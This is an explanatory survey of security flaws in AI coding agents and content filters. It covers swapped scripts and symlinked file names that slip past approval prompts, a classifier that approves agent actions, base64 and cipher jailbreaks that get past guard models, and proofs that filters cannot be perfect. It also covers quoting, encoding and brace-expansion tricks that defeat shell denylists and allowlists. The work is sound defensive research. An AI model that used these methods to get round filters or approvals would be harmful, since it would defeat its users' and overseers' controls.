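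An approval prompt can also show a file name that leads to a different file. In *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, the security company Wiz reported variations of this flaw in six coding assistants. A link inside a project could make a harmless-looking file name point to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine, much as in the attack on the Unix logging program. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* lists the six as Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf.

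The link can be in place before the prompt appears, so asking again later would not help. The harness has to resolve the path and display where it leads. Amazon Q had the further problem that it wrote to the file first and offered "Undo" afterwards. Amazon has fixed its version of the flaw (CVE-2026-12958).

### A script that changes after inspection

Sometimes the agent does the checking itself. Lavi, of the security company Arnica, tested this in *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw* (2026) by asking Cursor's agent to install a tool from a website he had set up. The agent searched the web for information about the tool, then downloaded and read the installation script. It also downloaded and analysed the program the script would install. It concluded that the installation was safe and ran the command given on the website.

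That command downloaded the script again and passed it straight to the shell. Lavi's server recognised a second request from the same client within five minutes and returned a different script, which read secrets from the agent's environment. The script sent back only the first three characters of an access token, to show that the attack worked without exposing a real secret. The agent still had the copy it had inspected, and running that copy would have prevented the attack.

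The inspection helped against cruder attacks, since the agent refused to install the tool from earlier, less convincing versions of the website. With a weaker model, Composer 1.5, the agent ran the installation command without reading the script, so the attacker didn't need a second version. But even the more careful model could not inspect a script it had never received.

Arnica reported the flaw to Cursor, which ruled it out of scope because, by Lavi's account, a user has to tell the agent to install software from an untrusted host. There is a reasonable argument that a user who chooses the host is responsible for that choice. Anyone who installs a stranger's program gives that stranger a great deal of control over the machine, and a program that is harmless today may download something harmful next week. A developer who reads the script in a browser before running the same command takes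 the same risk.

Lavi replies that real users would rarely make such an obvious choice. The installation instructions might be in a compromised project or in documentation that looks legitimate, or an earlier prompt injection might lead the agent to them. He also stresses that the attack got past the agent's own safety evaluation.

Cursor's argument shows that inspecting a script can't make an untrusted host safe, but it doesn't explain why an agent should inspect one script and run another, especially when the safe alternative is to run the file it already has. The user is responsible for choosing the host, but only the agent's developer can ensure that the agent runs the copy it inspected. Lavi's March 2026 post mentions no fix.

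### Approval by a classifier

Frequent approval prompts are tiresome, so vendors now offer modes in which another model approves actions. OpenAI describes its version for the coding agent Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex normally works inside a sandbox and needs approval for actions outside it. A separate agent now decides whether to approve them, considering what the user wants and how much damage the action could do. OpenAI keeps the two agents apart because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle.

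Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so the user had to step in only three times.

To find out what the reviewer misses, they tested it on artificial cases. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, extract secrets or upload data. When they included other kinds of harm, such as deleting files or tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to refuse. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of the cases in which the agent itself had gone too far.

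The reviewer decides just before an action, which leaves less time for things to change between approval and action than a stored approval does. But it can still approve a request that looks harmless if the effect depends on something it has not examined. It also never reviews actions that stay inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues say the system "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", because their own testers misled it.

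In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute reported that when Claude Code and Codex were approving their own commands, a malicious open-source project could get them to run an attacker's code during a security review. The researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* notes that the work fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. Neither that article nor The Hacker News (2026) quotes a reply from either company. The Hacker News reported no patch and no known attacks on real users.

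Both modes were optional at the time. By late August, Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code, the programmer Simon Willison notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). Willison was writing about a new attack by Johann Rehberger, who found the Gemini memory flaw. Rehberger claims the new attack works 80% of the time.

### Tying an approval to exact content

If an approval should apply only to what the user saw, the harness needs a reliable way to recognise it. A cryptographic hash provides one. It is a function that turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same value. SHA-256, a widely used example, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. An approval based on a hash works like this:

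1. The harness reads the content and displays it to the user.
2. If the user approves, the harness stores the hash of that content with the approval.
3. Before each later use, the harness reads the current content and computes its hash.
4. If the two values match, the harness runs the bytes it has just hashed. If they differ, it asks the user again.

In the last step, the harness must not read the file again before running it, because somebody could replace the file after the comparison.

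Suppose the approved file contains only the word "hello". The table gives the first 16 characters of the SHA-256 hash of this file and of two altered versions.

| Content of the file | Start of the hash | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e | Valid |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 | Void |
| hello, followed by a line break | 5891b5b522d5df08 | Void |

Capitalizing one letter or adding a line break that a reader would not notice produces an entirely different hash. By comparing hashes, the harness can detect that something changed, but not whether the change is dangerous or trivial. Cursor's MCP approvals have behaved the same way since version 1.3, though Charikov and colleagues do not say whether Cursor uses a hash.

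In the attack on Cursor's MCP approvals, the same person writes both the harmless version and the harmful one, so they could try many variations of each to find a pair with the same hash. For a good 256-bit hash, this takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer can make. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 are unsuitable because researchers have found such pairs for both.

The stored hash also has to come from the version that the user or agent checked. In the Cursor test, the installation script checked the downloaded program's hash against a value from Lavi's server. Whoever controls that server can change both the program and the value, so passing the check doesn't show that the program is safe.

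### What the hash leaves out

A hash covers only the data that goes into it. In CVE-2026-22708, the environment changed while the command stayed the same, so a hash of the command would still have matched. A script's hash also stays the same when its dependencies, the other programs and packages it uses, change, and a three-line script may load hundreds of packages. If the script downloads something each time it runs, the hash covers the address but not what the server returns. The table applies this to the cases above.

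| Case | What changed | Would a hash of the approved content help? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's start-up dialog | Nothing; the use came before the user's answer | No |
| Cursor's MCP entries | The command behind the name | Yes |
| MCP tool descriptions | The description | Yes |
| A remote MCP tool with the same description | The code on the server | No |
| Cursor's trusted commands | The environment variables | Only if the hash includes them |
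| Cursor's script inspection | The script, on the second download | Yes, if the harness checks the script before running it |

A harness can include more in the hash, such as the relevant environment variables and the exact version of every package. But a change to any of these would then void the approval. Suppose a project has 100 packages and each has a 1% chance of changing on any given day, independently of the others. The chance that none changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, so the user would have to approve the project again on nearly two days out of three.

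Developers can avoid some of this by pinning their package versions and updating them together, which replaces many small approvals with an occasional larger one. But the larger approval is harder to review, and security updates arrive later.

### The cost of asking again

Trębacz and colleagues say that when an agent asks for approval too often, some people turn the restrictions off, some approve commands they don't understand, and others write very broad rules. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command that begins with "python", which permits almost anything because a Python program can do most of what a shell can. Strict approvals can therefore reduce protection, even if each one works as designed.

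A high approval rate would not prove that people approve out of habit, since most requests may well be harmless. OpenAI's reviewer doesn't get tired, yet it approves about 99% of requests. To measure fatigue, a study would have to include requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

A harness can reduce the burden by showing only what has changed since the last approval. It can also convert the content to a canonical form before hashing it, so that a harmless difference such as an added space doesn't void the approval. This is safe only if the program that uses the content also ignores those differences. Many configuration files allow extra spaces between entries, but an added space in a shell command can change what the command does.

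An approval tied to a hash doesn't expire, so it can outlast the reason for it even if the content never changes. Rashidi describes PORTICO, which addresses this by giving the agent a temporary permission for each part of a task and withdrawing it when that part is finished. Using hashes with temporary permissions limits both what an approval covers and how long it lasts.

Hashes suit things that run often and change rarely, such as hooks, MCP configurations and tool descriptions. New approval prompts for these are rare enough that the user may read them. Hashes work much less well for an agent's individual shell commands, because the agent writes most of them for the task at hand and few will exactly match an earlier approval. Requiring an exact match would mean asking the user about nearly every command, which is why users adopted the broad rules. A sandbox that needs no approval for most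 actions, with a reviewer for the rest, is more practical for these commands, although the reviewer will sometimes be wrong.

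## Why encoded text gets past filters

A filter that searches for forbidden words catches only the spellings on its list, so an attacker can get past it by encoding the text. An approval tied to a hash is just as literal, but there the strictness helps the defender, because changing a single character voids the approval.

Encoded text gets past filters for three reasons. A keyword filter only matches characters, so it misses "hello" when base64 turns it into "aGVsbG8=". A classifier judges meaning, but vendors keep classifiers small and fast, and a small model may be unable to decode text that the main model reads easily. The main model may also decode a harmful request and comply, because its safety training covered encoded text less well than plain text. Decoding text before checking it helps keyword filters and classifiers, but a main model that complies needs better training or a check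 on its output.

### The base64 jailbreak of 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give the standard account of the training gap in *Jailbroken*. A language model first learns from an enormous and varied collection of text, which probably includes a good deal of base64. Later safety training covers a much narrower range, so the model can have skills that its safety training did not cover. Wei and colleagues call this problem mismatched generalization.

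One test of the idea used 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. In plain text, these got a harmful response from GPT-4 3% of the time and never from Claude v1.3. A base64 version of the attack raised the rates to 34% and 38%. Greater capability made the models less safe in this test. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

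That attack encoded the reply as well as the request. When only the request was encoded, the rates were 9% for GPT-4 and 0% for Claude, so encoding the input explains only part of the effect. An encoded reply also causes trouble for any output filter that expects plain text.

Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter built on a model that can't decode base64 can't flag a request written in it. The researchers could not inspect the companies' training data, so their evidence for the cause is indirect. The models they tested are also long out of date, and the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

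### Guard models that miss base64

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two guard models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These are language models that label a prompt as safe or unsafe. The researchers gave them 100 harmful prompts in plain text and in 19 encodings, with a line naming the encoding. The table shows how many each guard blocked.

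| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 99 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible characters between the letters | 83 | 71 |
| Full-width letters, as used in East Asian typesetting | 85 | 0 |
| Base64 | 0 | 0 |

Base64 was one of 12 ciphers and byte encodings in the test, and neither guard blocked more than two prompts in any of them.

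A block rate doesn't show whether a guard failed to decode a prompt or decoded it and classified it as safe. To tell these apart, the researchers trained a simple classifier (a probe) to recognise harmful plain text from the guard's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and then applied the probe to encoded prompts. With invisible characters, the probe detected harmful content in about 8 prompts per 100 that Llama Guard 3 passed as safe, and in about 7 for WildGuard. Better safety training might catch these. The figures were 17 and 23 before the researchers stopped the probe from scoring prompts used in its training. Even the lower figures show only that the information was present in the activations, and the guard may not have been able to use it.

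The probe gave no reliable reading for base64, so Zhang, Feng and colleagues leave open why it gets past the two guards. Most likely, the guards can't decode it. They are built on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that neither model could read base64.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about filters. According to Zhang, Feng and colleagues, it found that at least one filter caught nearly every jailbreak when the system checked both inputs and outputs. The two results are compatible because, if the main model decodes a request and answers in plain text, the output filter can read the answer even if the input filter missed the request.

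### Models that decode the text and still refuse

Later measurements give mixed support to the idea that mismatched generalization fully explains why encoded requests succeed. If it did, a model that can decode a harmful request would usually comply with it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested two Qwen2.5 models with 150 harmful requests in base64. About 21% of responses from the smaller model and 18% from the larger exceeded a fairly low threshold for harm. After pruning, which removes selected parameters from a model, the figures were 2% and 3%, so changing the model itself can help even when a filter cannot read the text.

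Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five models from 2024 to decode texts without following them. Across four simple ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered an average of 71% of harmless texts exactly, but only 46% of harmful instructions. GPT-4o averaged 48% and 42%, respectively. Maskey and colleagues interpret the drop as partial refusal.

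The results for individual ciphers support this only in part. With the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% to 64%. Its score for overlap with the correct text fell almost as much, from 1.00 to 0.65, as one would expect if it refused some texts. With Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but the overlap fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, which looks more like small mistakes in texts it did decode.

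A high refusal rate is also weak evidence that a model can tell harmful text from harmless text unless it is tested on both. Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave four small open models 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The table shows how many prompts the models refused when they were written in plain text and when they were written with look-alike letters, which the models could decode 88% to 98% of the time.

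| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Look-alike, harmful | Look-alike, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Under the encoding, Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless prompts as often as harmful ones, although it was the safest of the four models when judged by harmful prompts alone. Qwen2.5-7B gave a better result with a bold mathematical alphabet that it could read perfectly, refusing 86 harmful prompts and only 9 harmless ones. This is a clear case of a model decoding the text and refusing because the request is harmful. Llama-3.1-8B could read the bold alphabet equally well but refused 59 harmful prompts and 41 harmless ones, so a result for one encoding or model doesn't carry over to another.

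Rewriting requests as mathematics also has uneven results. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026), rewriting by fixed rules often had little effect, rewriting by a language model had more, and GPT-5 was the most resilient model. None of these studies tests the leading models of autumn 2026.

### Why an output filter cannot be perfect

A better filter could decode more encodings, which raises the question of whether it could ever handle them all. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove that a filter on outputs cannot, given four premises:

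1. Outputs have a maximum length, so their number is finite.
2. If the rules forbid a text, they also forbid every reversible rewriting of it, provided that the recipient knows how to reverse it.
3. The model can apply any rewriting that the user requests.
4. The filter examines only the output and does not know which rewritings the user can reverse.

Suppose such a filter forbids "hello" and allows "apple". A user could ask the model to swap the two words, so an output of "apple" might be a disguised "hello". By the second premise, the filter would also have to forbid "apple". The same argument applies to every other output it allows, so the filter must forbid everything or nothing.

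This means no filter can be guaranteed to catch encoded text, but it doesn't show that filters fail often. A user who tells the model to write "apple" for "hello" already knows the forbidden word and learns nothing from the answer. To learn something new, the user needs an encoding that works on text they have never seen, and the model has to apply it correctly. Glukhov and colleagues note that models often make mistakes when they do this, although a tool that runs code can do the encoding for them.

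The result also does not cover classifiers that read the whole exchange, because the input contains the request for a disguise, or methods that read a model's activations. Glukhov and colleagues make a separate argument about inputs. A prompt can contain a program, and Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permissible. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

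### Harmful wholes made of harmless parts

Reading the whole exchange does not help against what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. They write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each part e is harmless by itself and S is the structure that combines them. The argument assumes that the user knows S, can work out which requests produce the parts, and can make each request in a separate session. The filter then allows every part, correctly, and the user assembles the whole somewhere else. This goes further than the divided requests described earlier, where all the parts appeared in one conversation and a classifier could read them together.

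In the extreme case, a filter allows only two outputs. The user lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and asks for one bit of the forbidden text in each session. At 8 bits per character, the word "hello" would take 40 sessions, and a document of 3,000 characters would take 24,000.

Given these numbers, the argument also has practical limits. A provider may notice an account that opens thousands of nearly identical sessions. In the more ordinary version, someone who already knows how to assemble the parts may gain little from the model. Glukhov and colleagues say the risk needs to be assessed case by case. They recommend treating the matter as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on a better classifier.

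### Puzzles that take too long for the filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach an impossibility result by another route. Their filter fails because it has less computing time than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The answer is

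r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. As far as anyone knows, a solver without p and q has to do all the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. The creator knows p and q and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The solver squares ten times modulo n and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1024 by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16 directly. Real puzzles use many more squarings and primes far too large for anyone to find from n.

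The main theorem has these premises:

1. There is a source of innocent prompts with enough variety.
2. Time-lock puzzles exist.
3. The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals when it screens prompts.

Somebody could therefore construct a model and write harmful prompts for it that no filter of this kind can tell from innocent ones. Writing ordinary text involves many small random choices between words. The construction uses those choices to hide an instruction locked inside a puzzle, so the prompt looks innocent. The model recovers the choices, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction, but the filter has too little time to solve the puzzle.

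It is realistic to assume that the filter is weaker than the model, since an equally capable filter would be expensive, and operators might as well use it in place of the model. But the theorem shows only that a vulnerable model can exist, and Ball and colleagues admit that theirs may behave in a contrived way. They don't show that any public model looks for and solves hidden puzzles. Their result also doesn't justify missing base64, which even a very fast filter has time to decode.

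They reply that flaws in cryptography that once seemed artificial have later led to real attacks. Some evidence already supports this. According to Zhang, Feng and colleagues, Fairoze and colleagues (2026) built prompts that the main model could decipher but a filter with limited computing power could not. These prompts got past four production systems and 14 open guard models. This shows that a difference in computing power between filter and model can matter in practice, though it doesn't prove that every filter fails.

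Ball and colleagues' second theorem is about filtering outputs, and it applies even when the filter has more computing time than the model. It assumes that the harm is hidden and that neither the model nor the filter can look it up, so it does not apply to harm that is easy to recognise, such as a payment to a forbidden account. A further result covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. It relies on hidden marks in text that survive such rewriting, and Ball and colleagues say that fully provable schemes for making such marks do not yet exist.

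### When decoding happens after the check

In the basic decoding mistake, nothing changes between the check and the use. In an agent, however, decoding is often a separate event. If the filter checks the text at t_c, something decodes it at t_d, and the agent acts on it at t_u, then

t_c < t_d < t_u

and from t_d onwards the system is working with text that no filter has examined. The encoding gap has become a time gap, and a new check after t_d can close it. Where the decoding happens determines whether the harness has that opportunity.

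If the model decodes the text while reading it, the decoded version may never appear outside the model, so the harness has nothing more to check until the model replies or makes its next tool call. If the agent uses a tool to decode the text, the result passes through the harness, which can check it before returning it to the model.

The model can also decode the text in a later turn. Suppose a user uploads a file containing "aGVsbG8=" and asks for a summary. Three turns later, the user asks what the string means, and the model answers "hello". A filter that checks only new input finds the encoded string in the first turn and an innocent question in the fourth. As in the Gemini cases, the string was already in the context when the user asked about it.

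Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, documented an encoded prompt injection against CAI, a security-testing agent from Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches's company. The agent visited a test website with base64 text on one of its pages. CAI's guardrails checked the page in its encoded form, labelled it as data and let it through. The agent then decoded the text with its command-line tool and mistook the result for evidence of the kind of weakness it was looking for. It was preparing to run the decoded command when the researchers stopped it.

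Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then built a four-layer defence. They report that it stopped all 14 variants of the attack, added less than 12 milliseconds of delay and raised false alarms less than 0.1% of the time. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would handle encodings they did not think of.

### Decoding more than once

The obvious remedy is to decode text before checking it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) finds base64 in a prompt, decodes it and marks the result before a classifier checks it. Without this step, encoded prompts look like harmless ones to the classifier. *DecipherGuard* (2025) also decodes prompts first, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues report that it fixes much of the problem.

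One pass is not enough if someone has encoded the text twice. Encoding "hello" twice gives "YUdWc2JHOD0=", and a filter that searches for "hello" would get the following results:

| Decoding passes | Text | Does the filter find "hello"? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | YUdWc2JHOD0= | No |
| 1 | aGVsbG8= | No |
| 2 | hello | Yes |

A filter that decodes once would approve this text, and the agent could still recover the word. A safer procedure repeats both steps:

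1. Check the text as it arrived.
2. Decode any part that is in a known encoding.
3. Check the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing more decodes or the process reaches a fixed depth.
5. If text at the depth limit still decodes, refuse it or ask a person.

The last step matters because an attacker can get past a filter that approves whatever remains at the limit by adding enough layers. Repeated decoding of base64 alone would end even without a limit, because each layer adds at least a third to the length. A message of 10,000 characters can hold "hello" under at most 24 layers. Compressed files can expand enormously when decoded, so the filter also needs a size limit.

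A filter has to check the text after every decoding pass because decoding can go too far. The word "test", for example, is valid base64 and decodes to three meaningless bytes. A filter that decoded as far as possible before searching for "test" would miss the word.

Even a thorough decoder covers only the encodings on its list. The 19 encodings that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested can be combined into 19² = 361 sequences of two layers and 19³ = 6,859 of three. The decoder can skip many of these, because most text is not valid base64 or hexadecimal. But any text could be the output of a Caesar cipher, so the decoder would have to try all 25 shifts at each layer. Glukhov and colleagues' proof relies on a case that no list covers, a private code agreed between the user and the model.

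Some disguises are easier to remove. Standard Unicode normalisation replaces variant characters, such as full-width and bold mathematical letters, with their ordinary forms. With it, WildGuard would have received readable versions of the full-width prompts it missed completely. Look-alike letters from other alphabets need a separate substitution table. A filter can delete invisible characters, but some of them affect spelling in Persian and several Indian languages.

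The agent should also receive the version that the filter checked. If the filter decodes a copy but forwards the original, the model may decode the original differently and use text that the filter didn't check. However, replacing the original can damage a file or an image, so the harness may have to keep both versions and label them.

Outputs need the same treatment, since a model can encode its reply. Actions are often easier to check, because the bank needs the real account number even if the conversation encoded it. The payment rule that Uchibeke tested would therefore have worked however the prompt spelled the recipient's name. A check on the action comes after all the decoding, unless the tool itself decodes its input, as a shell can.

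### False alarms from ordinary base64

Email programs encode attachments in base64, and web pages, digital certificates and access tokens use it too. A filter that blocks all base64 would stop a coding agent from doing much of its normal work. Base64 is also hard to recognise. *Reflex-Guard* looks for groups of four characters from the base64 alphabet, but any four-letter English word matches. *Reflex-Guard* acknowledges that legitimate prompts can have the same patterns, so the pattern alone cannot justify a block.

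A filter can reduce false matches by requiring a longer string that decodes to readable text. Of a byte's 256 possible values, 95 are printable ASCII characters. Four base64 characters decode to three bytes, which, if random, are all printable about 5% of the time. Sixteen characters decode to 12 bytes, and the chance falls to (95/256)¹², or about 7 in a million. This rule would exclude most images and keys, so the classifier would mainly judge strings that somebody wrote as text. But it would also exclude compressed or encrypted text, which looks random until it is decompressed or decrypted.

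The classifier also raises false alarms. Llama Guard 3 blocked 23 of 100 harmless prompts in plain text and 39 with look-alike letters. WildGuard blocked 45 in plain text and 23 with look-alike letters. These prompts were on the same topics as the harmful ones, so false-alarm rates for ordinary traffic should be lower.

Mentioning an encoding can affect a model even when the text isn't encoded. Zhang, Xu and colleagues put plain text inside the template that announces an encoding. On two of their four models, the template did more than the altered letters to make harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. A filter that adds a label such as "decoded" could have a similar effect on the model behind it. Developers can test for this by putting harmless text through the same encoding, decoding and labelling, and counting how much the system refuses. *DecipherGuard*'s evaluation does part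 of this by combining the share of attacks stopped and the false alarm rate in a single score, so a guard can't do well by blocking everything.

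## Lists of forbidden shell commands in coding agents

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. Before a harness passes a command to the shell, it often checks the text against a denylist, a list of forbidden commands. The shell then interprets the text before running it, so the command that runs can differ from the text the harness checked, for example when the text is encoded. Many programs can also do the same job, and a denylist rarely names them all.

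### How a proposed command becomes a running program

Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode share a similar design, which Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe as three lists. Together with the shell's part, the process works like this:

1. The model proposes a command as a line of text.
2. If the text matches the denylist, the harness refuses it.
3. If it matches the allowlist, the harness runs it without asking.
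4. If it matches neither, a person or a reviewing model decides.
5. The shell receives the approved text. It replaces variables with their values, runs any nested command and inserts its output, splits the line into words, and removes quotation marks.
6. The shell starts the program named by the first word and gives it the other words as arguments.

Many harnesses compare the text as the model wrote it, before step 5. Suppose a rule forbids the word "hello".

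| Text in the command | Result | Does the filter find "hello"? |
|---|---|---|
| hello | hello | Yes |
| he"ll"o | hello | No |
| A variable whose value is "hello" | hello | No |
| "aGVsbG8=", sent through a base64 decoder | hello | No |

A list of forbidden commands fails when the agent checks a command against it before reducing the command to canonical form. Adding more spellings to the list cannot fix this, because the shell ignores extra pairs of quotation marks, so a command has infinitely many spellings. Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025) makes this point about Cursor. Backslash Security bypassed Cursor's denylist in four ways, including by encoding the forbidden command in base64 and by putting it in a script. Cursor first replied that users should have put shells on their lists too. It later told Backslash Security that it would deprecate the denylist in version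 1.3.

*GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, found ten of 11 open-source agents exposed. Only five of those ten results are evidence about filters, because the other five agents had no filter or relied on a sandbox that users can switch off. Goose and opencode, which compared raw text, let through 22 of 23 and 16 of 16 test cases, respectively. Cline and Roo Code, which first split the command into words, let through 2 of 13 and 4 of 18. Adversa AI chose the cases to defeat filters, so these figures do not show how often filters fail in normal use.

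A real attack also requires the model to propose the command. In Adversa AI's live tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused direct requests to run destructive commands but proposed the same commands when a project file presented them as routine work. The agent also had to be running commands without asking the user for approval.

### How Chen and Lin tested 1,709 denylists

Chen and Lin left disguised commands aside. They assumed that the harness matches every rule perfectly, and tested whether the lists themselves are complete.

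The researchers searched the settings files of GitHub projects for denylists and found them in 24,453 repositories for Claude Code, 1,253 for OpenCode and 142 for Codex. To save time, they randomly sampled 1,000 of the Claude Code repositories. Adding 573 from OpenCode and 136 from Codex gave 1,709 lists containing 13,332 rules, about eight per list. Most of the projects are obscure. Of the total, 1,629 had fewer than 100 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks), and only 11 had 1,000 or more.

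The study covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. Chen and Lin built a tool called ShellSieve to find programs that can perform them:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives a program's documentation and proposes arguments with which the program might perform one of the operations by itself.
2. ShellSieve runs the proposed command in a sandbox and checks its effect. To test reading, for example, it puts a random marker in a file and checks whether the marker appears in the output.
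3. If the test fails, the model receives the error message and can correct its proposal, up to five times.
4. ShellSieve compares the confirmed operations with those that each denylist blocks.

The sandbox test catches any alternative the model makes up, but the model can still miss real ones. The whole experiment took three hours and $25 in model fees on a standard Debian Linux system, so an attacker could afford to repeat it.

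A list counts as blocking an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs it. The list is fragile for that operation if another command can still perform it. For each operation o, the rate is

fragile lists for o / all lists that block o

Lists that ignore an operation do not count, because their authors may not have wanted to block it.

The rate ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the file operation, which Rashidi calls the class of bypass. It never fell below 46.2% for any of the three agents or 44.4% for any level of popularity. The most popular projects had the lowest rate for four of the seven operations, but with only 11 projects, this is weak evidence that their developers write better lists.

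One project had six rules to stop its agent from printing environment files, which often contain passwords. The rules named the usual programs for viewing and searching text, but not programs for copying and comparing files, which can also print them. Chen and Lin also found a gap in a list that Anthropic built into Claude Code's auto mode. The list names programs that can run arbitrary code, and auto mode sends calls to these programs to a reviewing model even if the user's allowlist permits them. The list omitted a standard text-processing program that can start a shell. They reported this to Anthropic, and the report was still under review when they wrote the paper.

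To block reading fully, the fragile lists needed an average of 217 more commands, compared with 97 for writing, 54 for deletion and 3 for changing permissions. The study's comparison of single-purpose and multi-purpose commands covers only 144 commands, so the 217 may include several forms of the same one.

### What the percentages do not show

The study's percentages describe what an attacker could do after gaining control of the commands that the agent proposes. The experiment involved no coding agents, and the study does not measure how often anyone attacks them or how often an agent uses an unlisted command to do something its user wanted to forbid.

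The definition of fragility is also strict, because a single unblocked alternative makes a list fragile. It also depends on inferring the list author's aim from the rules, and that inference can be wrong. Suppose a rule forbids deleting whole directories at once. Because such a command also deletes individual files, the list counts as blocking deletion. If the agent can still delete files one at a time, the list is fragile by this definition, although its author may have meant to allow this. Chen and Lin acknowledge that finding out the real aim would require interviews.

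A command that gets past the denylist may still need approval before it runs. Chen and Lin give this little weight because users accept 93% of approval requests, a figure they take from Anthropic, though that rate alone doesn't prove that people approve out of habit. The study also doesn't count protection from a sandbox. But it leaves out network access, chained commands and disguised spellings too, so it misses many ways around a denylist.

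The evidence for why the lists have gaps is weaker than the evidence that the gaps exist. Chen and Lin conclude that list writers overlook lesser-known commands and deliberately leave out versatile ones. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing. Commands that perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. However, a command that can do more is relevant to more lists, so this difference would appear even if no one had left anything out on purpose.

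They reject another explanation, that the people who write the lists miss commands whose abilities are hidden. Of the commands whose short documentation mentions an operation, 40.1% were confirmed bypasses, compared with 5.7% of the rest. But many of the rest can't perform the operation, so a fairer test would compare only commands that can.

### When an allowlist misreads the command

An allowlist doesn't have to name every dangerous command, because any command not on it needs approval. It still fails if the harness wrongly determines what a permitted command will do. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes this flaw in Cursor from version 1.3.4 up to, but not including, version 2.0. When Cursor ran commands automatically, an attacker could use brace expansion, a shorthand that the shell turns into several words, to hide a second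 command inside the arguments of a permitted one. Cursor's check detected only the permitted command, but the shell ran both.

HiddenLayer reported the flaw on 29 July 2025 and confirmed the fix on 5 November. Cursor had already fixed a similar flaw in version 1.3. *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how nested commands in ordinary notation got past the allowlist in that earlier case. The later flaw still let nested commands through when they were written differently. Adversa AI also tried brace expansion and found no bypass in the agents it surveyed, so one parser passing a test is weak evidence that another will.

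The harness must also interpret arguments the same way as the program that receives them. RyotaK (2026), in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, tested a set of read-only programs that Claude Code ran without approval unless their arguments matched a list of dangerous patterns. The tests found errors that even a perfect copy of the shell's parser would not have caught. Some patterns missed dangerous options. Another blocked only the full name of a Git option, although Git also accepts abbreviated names. In a third case, the filter treated the name of the program to be run as the value of the option before it.

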